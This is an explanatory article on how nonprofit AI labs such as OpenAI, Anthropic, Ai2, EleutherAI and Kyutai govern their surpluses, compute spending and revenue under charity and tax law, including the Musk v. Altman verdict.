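# How nonprofit AI labs can tie their surpluses, computing power and revenue to their mission

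## What is a surplus at a nonprofit AI lab, and who could end up with it?

A nonprofit AI lab develops or studies artificial intelligence for a stated purpose, usually some version of the public good, and has no shareholders. If it takes in more money than it spends, the difference is its surplus. The lab may earn a surplus of any size and save it for a bad year or spend it on its work. It may pay its managers salaries, but it may not pay dividends or otherwise hand the surplus to the people who control it. Lawyers and economists call this rule the nondistribution constraint, and charity law adds further prohibitions.

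OpenAI began under this rule in 2015. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, still operates under it. OpenAI has since moved its business into a company that a nonprofit controls but whose investors expect a share of its earnings. In such an arrangement, how much of a surplus goes to the mission depends largely on contracts the lab signs years before it has one.

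### Why people might trust a firm without owners

In *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann defines a firm's owners as the people who have both the right to control the firm and the right to take its net earnings. In most firms the same people hold both rights, because people who control a firm but gain nothing from its earnings have little reason to run it efficiently. A nonprofit has no owners under this definition, because its board has control but no one may take the earnings.

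Hansmann's best-known explanation for why nonprofits survive despite this apparent handicap is contract failure, which he described in an earlier article, "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise" (1980). The theory applies when buyers cannot judge the product. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) restates it with hospitals, nursing homes and colleges as the standard cases. A patient in an emergency, for example, can neither shop around nor tell good treatment from adequate treatment. The owner of a for-profit hospital could cut quality, charge the same price and keep the savings. The manager of a nonprofit hospital has less reason to do this because they cannot take the savings home. Patients who understand this will prefer the nonprofit.

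Donors are in a worse position than patients because they pay for something that other people receive. Someone who gives an AI lab $1 million for safety research cannot easily tell whether the lab did $1 million more of it, or would have done the same work anyway and freed up money for something else. If the lab had owners, that money could end up with them. The nondistribution constraint prevents this, and the donor can know that without auditing the lab.

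Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned the idea into an economic model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* and showed that even a completely self-interested founder may choose nonprofit status. Giving up the chance to pocket profits later makes the founder's promises believable to donors, volunteers, customers and employees, who commit themselves before they know how the founder will treat them. OpenAI's early hiring fits the model. Its co-founder Greg Brockman offered ten leading researchers a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Many of the researchers were also worried about the dangers of AI, though, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's nonprofit status influenced their decision to accept lower pay.

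Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that Hansmann's theory conflates donors with customers and works only for donors. This seems right for AI labs, at least where the customers are businesses. A software firm that pays for access to a model can try it on its own code and switch to a rival next month, but a donor has no such test. So the more a lab relies on sales, the less Hansmann's argument explains why its legal form matters.

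*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, rejects the theory for customers too, on different grounds. It argues that nonprofit managers who cannot take profits can still benefit by working less. Poor quality saves effort as well as money, so they will also be tempted to provide it, and customers who cannot judge quality will not catch them. Nonprofit status also fails to separate honest providers from dishonest ones, because an untrustworthy and inefficient provider gives up even less by adopting it. This is a good objection to treating nonprofit status as a sign of quality. But the nondistribution constraint still stops a nonprofit from paying out its surplus as dividends, which is the point that matters here, even though it does little to ensure that managers spend the money well.

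Hwang and Lund ask why nonprofits also control companies whose products are easy to judge. A foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg, for example, and a set of nonprofits owns IKEA. They argue that a shared purpose can serve some of the functions that shareholders serve in other companies, by giving managers a direction and staff a reason to make an effort. If they are right, a lab that visibly stops pursuing its mission loses some of that direction and motivation as well as its reputation.

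### Why computing power brings in investors

A donor-funded lab gets its money from gifts, grants and its own earnings, and has no investors. EleutherAI, which studies how AI systems reach decisions and maintains widely used training datasets, runs on less than $3 million a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that its leaders declined a prominent venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million for it if they dropped its charitable status.

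An investor-backed lab also has a nonprofit owner or controller, but its business is run through a company whose investors have a claim on the returns. Labs move from the first form to the second mostly because of the price of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train AI models and run them for users.

Compute is the largest cost at every leading developer whose accounts are open enough to check. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 58 per cent, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Figures that the research group Epoch AI drew from those accounts put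 compute at about 57 per cent of MiniMax's costs and 62 per cent of Z.ai's, and staff at 15 and 23 per cent.

OpenAI's figures are larger still. It spent about $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of about $13 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion of that on research and development, and TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of the research money went to Microsoft, which invests in OpenAI and supplies it with computing power. For 2026, OpenAI had committed to roughly $50 billion of compute, about three times its 2025 compute budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

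A lab has to find this money early. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to training and research, which earn money only if a later model sells.

Donations do not raise that much money. OpenAI reports in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024) that it raised $137 million in cash donations in its early years, along with computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. By 2019 it estimated that it would need around $10 billion, more than seventy times the cash it had raised. In 2025 it spent $137 million about every day and a half. Loans suit research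 poorly because they must be repaid even if the research fails. A nonprofit also cannot sell shares, because a share is a claim on the surplus and the nondistribution constraint exists to prevent such claims.

OpenAI got around this by putting a company underneath the nonprofit and letting investors buy into it. OpenAI (2019) said in *OpenAI LP* that it needed billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Investors and employees would receive returns up to a fixed ceiling, the nonprofit would own everything above it, and the nonprofit's board would stay in control. The company raised a little over $100 million at first and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

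None of this applies to a lab that does not want to build the largest models, because the pressure to take investors' money comes from the ambition to compete at the frontier. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said its chatbot cost about $6 million to train, which some nonprofits could afford, though it is double EleutherAI's whole budget. EleutherAI and Ai2 have turned towards work that companies neglect, such as Ai2's tools for detecting illegal fishing.

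### One year in an invented lab

Suppose a nonprofit AI lab receives $30 million in cash from donors in one year. A cloud company also gives it $20 million worth of in-kind compute, which is computing power that a supplier donates or discounts instead of giving money. Customers pay $50 million to use the lab's models. The lab uses $55 million worth of compute, including the free $20 million, and pays its staff $27 million. It also has a revenue share, a contract that pays a partner a percentage of sales whether or not there is a profit. The partner resells the lab's models and takes 20 per cent, or $10 million.

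| $ million | Donors only | Investors instead of donors | Investors, some years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| In-kind compute | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sales | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Income** | **100** | **70** | **120** |
| Compute, including in-kind | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| Pay | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Revenue share (20% of sales) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Costs** | **92** | **92** | **108** |
| **Surplus or loss** | **8** | **−22** | **12** |
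| New money from investors | 0 | 30 | 0 |

When donors are its only funders, the lab has 8 left after paying staff, suppliers and the reseller what it owed them. All of it is cash, because the lab records the in-kind compute as both income and an expense and could not have saved it. The right to what is left is called the residual claim, and in a donor-funded lab no person holds it. The board can save the 8 or spend it on the lab's purpose.

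In the second column, the 30 comes from investors instead of donors. The lab does the same work for the same customers and still ends the year with 8 in the bank. But the investors' 30 paid for shares in the company, so it doesn't count as income. The accounts therefore show a loss of 22, and the 8 is what remains of the investors' capital. Unlike the donors, the investors now have a claim on every future surplus.

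In the third column, sales have doubled and the company has a surplus of 12. If investors hold three-quarters of the shares and the nonprofit holds one quarter, 9 belongs to the investors and 3 to the nonprofit. The company doesn't have to pay any of it out. If it reinvests the 12 well, everyone's shares gain value in the same proportions. A return cap limits how much each investor may receive, so it would shift the split towards the nonprofit once investors had reached it. The reseller has taken 20, which is more than the entire surplus, and would have taken the same amount even if the company had made heavy losses that year.

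Real revenue shares can be just as large. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as its own revenue, pays for the computing capacity and also pays the cloud company a share, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20 per cent of similar sales of its models as its own revenue and did not pay for the computing capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing.

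A lab that wants its money to serve its mission has to govern its revenue and compute as well as its surplus, because a frontier lab has no surplus for most of its life. Anthropic, founded in 2021, made its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the spring of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. A contract can also send revenue to a partner before anyone works out whether there is a surplus. Compute accounts for over half of the spending, and whoever divides it between products, new models and safety research decides much of what the lab does. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute.

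### Control and money

Hansmann's two rights can also be held separately in an investor-backed lab, and a nonprofit may hold one without the other. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes an unusually clean separation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. A body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a class of stock that lets it elect a majority of the board but entitles it to no money. Under the plan in the filing, a company belonging to the seven founders receives a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights. Another class, held mainly by Anthropic's strategic business partners, earns what ordinary shares earn but has no votes except where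 the law requires them.

Hwang and Lund count Anthropic as a nonprofit enterprise because of the trust's control. It would count as an investor-owned company if it were classified only by who receives its earnings.

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has some of each right. It controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that has run the business since October 2025, and holds ordinary shares that rise and fall in value with everyone else's, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. *November update*, a reading of the 2025 restructuring by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, lists the foundation's powers as the sole right to appoint the company's directors, a shared right to dismiss them, and approval over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a model's release.

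OpenAI presents the shareholding as a way to align long-term incentives "around impact and growth". The shareholding also means the body that can halt a release becomes poorer if the halt lowers the company's value. The stock held by Anthropic's trust creates no such conflict, but it will never provide money for the mission.

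## What does charity law forbid, and who can enforce it?

A US nonprofit lab is incorporated under state law, which imposes the nondistribution constraint and holds the lab to the purpose in its founding documents. If the lab also wants exemption from income tax and tax deductions for its donors, it must meet the conditions in section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) applies. OpenAI's nonprofit is a 501(c)(3) organisation. Anthropic is a for-profit company, so these rules do not bind it.

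To qualify, a lab must have founding documents that limit it to charitable, scientific or educational purposes, and must work mainly for those purposes in practice. OpenAI's articles state that its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The articles also rule out working for "the private gain of any person", as the open letter Not For Private Gain (2025) points out.

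A charity may change how it pursues its purpose. OpenAI told the IRS in 2016 that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit companies and no role in developing commercial products, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. It has since done both. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, saw no problem in this, because plans can change and OpenAI had reported the changes on its tax returns. So a charity does not break the law just by selling products or working with investors, but it can, depending on who benefits and who is in control.

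### Payments to insiders

No part of a charity's net earnings may benefit a private shareholder or individual. Lawyers call a breach of this rule private inurement. The rule covers insiders, meaning founders, directors, executives and others with influence over the organisation, and even a small benefit breaks it. If the donor-funded lab in the earlier example ended its year with $8 million and its directors voted to share the money among themselves, that would be inurement. So would paying a founder double the market rent for a data centre she owns. Insiders may still do business with a charity on fair terms. When OpenAI applied for its exemption, its assets included a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, a founding director who is now its chief executive.

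Section 4958 of the tax code lets the IRS tax an insider who takes too much from a lab, instead of revoking the lab's exemption. Revocation would punish the organisation that lost the money. Suppose a lab pays its director $1 million for work worth $600,000. The director must return the extra $400,000 with interest and pay a 25 per cent tax on it, or $100,000. A director who does not return the money in time owes a further 200 per cent, or $800,000. Board members who knowingly approved the deal owe a separate tax, which in this case would reach its $20,000 cap.

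A board can protect itself by leaving decisions about pay to members with no stake in them, comparing the pay with what similar organisations offer and recording its reasons. The IRS then has to show that the pay was unreasonable. OpenAI reported on its 2021 tax return that a committee of disinterested board members set its top managers' pay using comparability data. But the comparison may include for-profit companies, which makes the rule weak in AI. For-profit rivals pay leading researchers millions of dollars, so a nonprofit lab can lawfully spend on salaries much of what would otherwise be surplus.

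For 2024, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* reports no excessive payments of this kind. The nonprofit had one employee that year and spent $14,076 on pay and benefits, because the rest of OpenAI's staff worked for the companies under it. Section 4958 also covers benefits that a charity provides through a company it controls, so paying people through such a company does not avoid the rule.

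### Benefits to outsiders

A charity may not serve the private interests of outsiders either, unless the benefit to them is incidental to its charitable work. For example, a lab that publishes a free tool for testing AI models gives an incidental benefit to every company that sells models. But if a lab spent most of its budget improving one chipmaker's software and gave the results only to that chipmaker, it would confer a forbidden private benefit, even if it paid the chipmaker nothing.

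The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998), a published opinion on charities that go into business with investors, reviews how courts have applied this rule. In one case, a nonprofit hospital gave seven doctors control over patients' care and the income from it, and guaranteed them payments for supervision. The hospital lost its exemption even though it had an independent board. In another, for-profit companies that owned a self-improvement course called est used contracts to direct a nonprofit in Hawaii. They had no formal power over it and charged it reasonable amounts, but the court still refused the exemption because they could use the nonprofit to further their business.

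The Hawaii case matters for any lab that depends on one supplier of compute. If the supply contract specified which models the lab trained and who could sell them, the lab could have a private-benefit problem even if the price was fair and the supplier had no seat on the lab's board.

### Business income and closing down

A charity may run a business unrelated to its purpose, but it pays tax on the profit and may lose its exemption if such business becomes a substantial part of what it does. A business does not count as related just because its profit funds the mission. A lab that exists to improve medical diagnosis could probably sell hospitals access to a diagnostic model without owing this tax. If it rented its idle chips to a film studio, it would owe the ordinary corporate rate of 21 per cent on the profit.

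It is harder to say whether selling a general-purpose chatbot is a related or unrelated business. The IRS notes that selling prescription medicines promotes health, but that this alone does not make a pharmacy a charity. Similarly, a lab selling a chatbot on ordinary commercial terms would need to show more than that people find it useful.

A charity that is a partner in a venture must count its share of the venture's unrelated income as its own. If the venture is a corporation, it pays tax on its own profits, and the charity can usually receive dividends from it tax-free. This is one reason charities put commercial work into subsidiaries. OpenAI's nonprofit reported no unrelated business revenue for 2024.

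A charity must also dedicate its assets permanently to charitable purposes. If a lab closes, it pays its creditors and passes what remains, including chips, patents and models, to another charity or to government. If it sells assets, it must get a fair price and keep the proceeds for its purpose. Rules that keep assets committed to a purpose through a sale or closure are called asset locks. This one protects only the value of the assets, so a lab may sell its best model to a company if the price is fair.

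### Sharing a venture with investors

Most of the law on charities that share a business with investors comes from rulings about hospitals. In a 1998 ruling, the IRS imagined two charities that each moved their entire hospital into a company owned jointly with a for-profit hospital chain. Both charities needed money, and both companies paid each owner in proportion to its contribution. The IRS concluded that one charity would keep its tax exemption and the other would lose it.

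| | Keeps its exemption | Loses its exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats the charity fills | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Board's duty | Community benefit overrides profit | No binding charitable duty |
| Payouts to owners | Board decides on all of them | Board decides only above a required minimum |
| Day-to-day manager | Independent company | Investor's subsidiary, which can renew its own contract |
| Contracts the board must approve | All above a set yearly cost | Only "unusually large" ones |

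If a lab moves its staff, models and chips into a company with investors, the safest course is to copy the middle column. The lab would appoint a majority of the directors and write into the company's documents that the mission comes before profit. Its directors would also have to approve budgets, payouts and large contracts, especially those for computing power.

In *St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these ideas to a hospital partnership. St. David's was a charity that ran hospitals in Austin, Texas. In 1996 it put all of them into a partnership with HCA, a national for-profit chain, and each side appointed half of the board. St. David's held 45.9 per cent of the partnership, according to Mondaq's *Federal jury issues taxpayer favored ruling in whole hospital joint venture*. The IRS decided that the charity had given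 up control and revoked its tax exemption.

St. David's argued that control was irrelevant because the hospitals did charitable work, such as free emergency care. The court agreed that the hospitals did charitable work but rejected the argument. If investors have "formal or effective control", courts presume that the venture serves the investors' interest in profit, however much good it also does.

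The court then asked whether each of the charity's powers would work in practice. St. David's could veto board decisions, but it could not start anything new without HCA's votes. The board dealt only with major decisions, while an HCA subsidiary ran the hospitals under a contract lasting until 2050 and took 1 per cent of net revenues as part of its fee. The partnership's chief executive had to report each year on charity care but apparently produced no report until the IRS began its audit, and St. David's did not claim to have punished him. St. David's could also ask to dissolve the partnership in some circumstances, but neither partner could then compete in Austin for two years. St. David's would not have survived that, while for HCA it would only have been unpleasant.

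The appeals court left the question of control for trial, and in March 2004 a jury found for St. David's without giving reasons. The government dropped its appeal, sparing the hospital a bill that its chief executive put at nearly $40 million, according to *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004). So a charity with half of the board can keep its exemption, but this is not guaranteed. In the IRS's *Determination Letter 201744019* (2017), a charity that had leased its hospital to a for-profit operator lost its exemption. The lease required a charity-care policy, but the IRS concluded that the charity could not enforce a community-benefit standard. The IRS is more lenient about side projects. In a 2004 ruling that Mondaq describes, it let a university keep its exemption while taking part in a joint venture that was an insubstantial part of its work.

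Two points in the court's reasoning apply to AI labs. First, a veto gives a nonprofit only limited control. A nonprofit that can halt a model's release can prevent some harm, but it cannot use that power to order more safety research or a cheaper product for schools. Second, a charity with little bargaining power may accept terms it dislikes. The court noted that St. David's needed the partnership to survive financially, whereas HCA merely wanted to enter a new market. A lab that cannot train its next model without an investor's money or chips is in a similar position.

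OpenAI's nonprofit had stronger formal control than St. David's did, because its board governed the whole business. But when the board fired Altman in 2023, he got his job back within days (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). A court deciding whether the nonprofit had effective control would look at why he was reinstated.

The hospital cases no longer apply directly to OpenAI. They rely on a tax rule that attributes a partnership's activities to its owners. The company OpenAI set up in 2019 was a partnership, but OpenAI Group is a corporation, which tax law treats as separate from its shareholders. The IRS therefore cannot automatically treat everything OpenAI Group does as the foundation's own activity, though the foundation must still show that it works mainly for its charitable purpose and that any private benefit is incidental.

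### Why the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity

Every 501(c)(3) organisation is either a public charity or a private foundation. A private foundation typically gets its money from one person, family or company and lives on its investments. Congress set stricter rules for private foundations because they do not depend on continuing public support. Section 4942 requires a grant-making foundation to pay out about 5 per cent of the value of its investments each year. Section 4943 limits a private foundation's stake in any business. According to the IRS guidance that Longterm Wiki reproduces, a foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20 per cent of a company's voting stock, or 35 per cent if an unrelated outsider controls the company. A holding of up to 2 per cent is always allowed.

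The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains that the OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, is a public charity, so the payout rule does not apply to it. If it were a private foundation, it would have to pay out 5 per cent of its $130 billion, or $6.5 billion, a year. The limit on business holdings would be an even bigger problem. Regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors, and the foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, so it would probably have to give up the control that is supposed to protect the mission.

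The foundation's status rests on a calculation in its tax return. A charity qualifies as publicly supported if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public or from government. Gifts from any one donor count only up to 2 per cent of total support, unless the donor is itself a government body or a publicly supported charity. Between 2020 and 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit received $7.69 million in gifts and $1.18 million in investment income, and it counted all of the gifts as public support:

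7.69 ÷ (7.69 + 1.18) = 86.75 per cent

An organisation with a stake worth $130 billion therefore avoids the private-foundation rules because of gifts worth less than $8 million. The test measures income, not wealth, so a rise in the value of the shares does not affect the result. Gains from selling the shares are also excluded. Dividends do count, as investment income, and on the 2020–24 figures another $14 million of dividends or interest would have pushed the public share of support below a third. OpenAI Group could easily pay that much. The foundation would not necessarily lose its public-charity status, because a charity that passes the test in one year keeps its status through the next, and one with as little as 10 per cent public support can qualify if other facts favour it.

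These figures cover the years before the restructuring of October 2025. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity, though some commentators have suggested that the restructuring turned it into a private foundation. The classification matters for the mission because a public charity, unlike a private foundation, has no fixed minimum to pay out. The foundation's board decides how much to give away and when, subject to the foundation's purpose and agreements.

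### Who can bring a case

The people a charity is meant to help usually cannot sue it, and for a lab that promises to benefit humanity, they would include everyone. State attorneys general act for the public instead, and can demand records, sue to recover misused assets, seek the removal of directors and oppose major transactions. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee it. California was investigating the planned conversion by January 2025, according to a news report cited in Charity Navigator's *Openai Inc*. The two attorneys general eventually let the restructuring go ahead in return for 20 concessions, by the count in Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). Because they settled the matter by agreement, no court ruled on whether OpenAI's original plan would have broken charity law.

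The IRS can audit a charity, tax insiders under section 4958 or revoke the exemption. Revocation is a serious threat to a lab that depends on donations, because its donors would lose their tax deductions. It is a weaker threat to a company-funded lab that makes losses, because that lab has little income to tax. The IRS can also be slow. The letter released in 2017 revoked the hospital owner's exemption with effect from February 2011.

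Enforcement also depends on money and staff. Aprill and Chan Loui, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, warn that depleted budgets will make it hard for state and federal regulators to intervene effectively. A state charity office that challenges OpenAI faces a company with billions of dollars at stake and a large legal team.

Donors can rarely sue. Someone who makes an ordinary gift to a charity gives up any general right to police how the charity behaves. A donor has a better chance if the gift came with specific conditions, or if the donor can show that it created a charitable trust, meaning property that the recipient must hold for a stated purpose. Elon Musk tried to show that his donations had created such a trust.

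### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million through an intermediary before leaving its board in 2018, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He started a rival developer, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. He testified to the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity". He argued that he had given the money to a charity devoted to the public benefit, and that Altman and Greg Brockman had turned it into a business that made them rich.

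OpenAI (2025) asked the court that October to reject four of Musk's claims before trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. Breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment were the main claims at trial in spring 2026. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach through its $10 billion investment in 2023. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

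OpenAI's lawyers replied that no binding agreement required it to remain purely nonprofit, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports. They also pointed to the cost of advanced AI. The first argument mattered more legally, because cost would not excuse a breach if Musk's gifts had created a trust whose terms ruled out investors.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide the merits of his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. The court found that Musk knew, or should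 have known, about OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure years before he sued. Microsoft won on the same ground.

According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused before then to end the case for lateness. Musk had offered a different timeline that put his charitable-trust claim within the three-year limit.

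Musk called the result a technicality and said the only question was when Altman and Brockman enriched themselves, not whether they did. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had rejected Musk's whole account, finding his stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". He also described the suit as an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Both men overstate what the jury decided. The jurors evidently did not believe Musk's timeline, but they made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, so the verdict neither clears OpenAI nor supports Musk's claim that it stole a charity.

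So no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether taking on investors breached it, or what the remedy for a breach would be. The verdict also shows how hard it is for a donor to time such a suit. OpenAI changed its structure in steps over several years, and a donor who sues at the first step may have little harm to point to but may be too late after the last. California's attorney general has more time, because state law allows ten years for suits over charitable assets.

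Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In July 2026 IBTimes Australia still reported only that he had vowed to appeal. It also reported that xAI had an appeal under way, but in a separate case about trade secrets. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk's appeal would be difficult, and Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that such rulings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances. Even if Musk won, he would probably only get another chance to argue that OpenAI had broken its promises.

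## How do donor-funded labs keep money and inventions tied to their purpose?

Charity law lets a lab's board spend money on anything within the lab's purpose, and a purpose such as AI research for the common good is broad. Donors who want more say must agree conditions with the lab before they give. The lab sets its own rules on how much it saves, what it sells and on what terms companies may use its inventions. The rules on inventions matter most because a donor-funded lab has no shareholders to pay, and private owners profit from its work mainly through spin-outs, which are companies its researchers start to sell what they developed there.

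### Conditions on gifts

A restricted gift is money a lab may use only for a purpose the donor has named. If a donor gives $5 million for research into detecting deception by AI models, the lab has to account for it separately and may not spend it on a chatbot. Anything left at the end of the year adds to the lab's reported surplus but stays restricted. The restriction changes little if the lab would have done the research anyway.

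Government grants have even stricter terms. Ai2 is building fully open AI models for American scientists with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the NSF. Ai2 may charge to federal grants only the costs that federal rules allow, and may have to repay any that the government later rejects, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 407615* (2026), a copy of Ai2's federal audit for 2025. Ai2 adds a flat 10 per cent for overheads. A lab cannot build up much of a surplus on those terms. Ai2 spent $2.33 million of federal money in 2025, and the auditors reported no problems.

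Donors can also promise money and pay it later, but a lab cannot spend the money until it arrives. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. It received about $137 million in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. OpenAI had expected to spend only a small part of the $1 billion at first, so the gap does not show that anyone broke a promise. By 2019, however, OpenAI was raising money from investors.

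The French lab Kyutai also received less than its headline figure. Its three donors launched it in November 2023 with a reported €300 million: Xavier Niel of the telecoms group Iliad, Rodolphe Saadé of the shipping company CMA CGM, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Kyutai's director, Patrick Pérez, told Paris councillors in September 2024 that the real total was lower, according to the transcript in Ville de Paris' *La recherche sur l'IA a Paris* (2025). Iliad and CMA CGM had committed €100 million each and did not plan to give more.

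### What happens to a surplus

A donor-funded lab that has money left over can save it, spend it on its work or give it to another nonprofit. Many nonprofits have a reserve policy, a board rule on how much to save and who may draw on the savings. For example, a lab might aim to save enough to cover six months of spending, so that it could finish its projects if a donor left.

Ai2 had a surplus in each of the last four years of accounts in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, and gifts made up at least 99 per cent of its income each year.

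| $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 53.0 | 103.2 | 110.9 | 205.8 |
| Spending | 43.6 | 97.3 | 110.9 | 145.4 |
| **Surplus** | **9.3** | **5.9** | **0.0** | **60.4** |
| Net assets at year end | 10.2 | 15.9 | 18.1 | 81.5 |

Ai2 had a $60.4 million surplus in 2024 but did not end the year with a large reserve. The value of its land, buildings and equipment rose that year from $3.5 million to $63.5 million, according to the copy of its tax return on Siviq, a site with data on nonprofits. Without those assets, which can't be used to pay salaries, Ai2 had about $18 million at the end of 2024. That would cover a little over six weeks' spending, compared with almost seven weeks' a year earlier. Ai2's board could have chosen a larger reserve, because donors had placed no restrictions on its net assets.

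Kyutai's founding gifts serve as its reserve. Pérez told the councillors that the gifts would last some years, but fewer if the lab used much more computing power, and that he had started looking for other donors. In May 2026 Kyutai put some of its money into a second nonprofit, KE:SAI, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI* (2026). KE:SAI has offices in Tübingen and Paris and will first develop open self-driving software. That money still supports open research, but it is no longer part of Kyutai's reserve.

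EleutherAI has much less to save. Its budget is under $3 million, so a six-month reserve would be less than $1.5 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists its backers as the foundations Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network and the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI. Its head, Stella Biderman, says big foundations keep asking her how they can know that EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI". She can point to the $100 million she turned down, which is good evidence about her but does not bind her successors.

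### Selling services and licences

A lab can also earn money by selling services or licensing its inventions to companies. An exclusive licence, which lets only one company use an invention, usually brings in the most money but benefits the public least. A lab can instead let researchers use a model for free and charge businesses, or choose a permissive licence, which lets anyone build and sell products with the model without paying.

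Ai2 and Kyutai give most of their work away, so they have little left to license. Ai2 earned $233,276 from royalties and licences in 2024, about 0.1% of its income. Kyutai (2023) promised in its founding statement to share the models, code and technical details of every project. It released its first model, a voice assistant called Moshi, under permissive licences. When businesses asked for help with Moshi in 2024, Pérez replied that the technology was free and they should manage on their own, because his team of eight had no time to help.

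Kyutai now sells that help through Kyutai Transfer, a subsidiary it opened in the summer of 2026. Paquette (2026) reports in *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif* that the subsidiary can sell advice, training and technical assistance, and can start or buy into other companies. A Kyutai spokeswoman compared it to the subsidiaries of the Institut Curie, a French cancer research centre, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. She said Kyutai would keep publishing all its work, including work done with partners. Musset (2026) reports in *Kyutai, le laboratoire d'IA de Xavier Niel, se lance dans le commercial* that the subsidiary's revenue is meant to help pay for research and that Kyutai rejects any comparison with OpenAI.

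Kyutai is right that the two cases differ, at least for now. OpenAI set up its company in 2019 to sell investors a claim on its returns. Neither Paquette nor Musset mentions outside investors in Kyutai Transfer, and if Kyutai owns all of it, only Kyutai can receive its profits. The subsidiary's power to buy shares in other companies deserves more attention, because those companies will have other shareholders.

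### Who gains from open release

A lab that releases its work openly gives up the surplus it would have earned by selling it. Kyutai offers Moshi for free, so users keep the value that Kyutai would have had left over after costs if it had charged.

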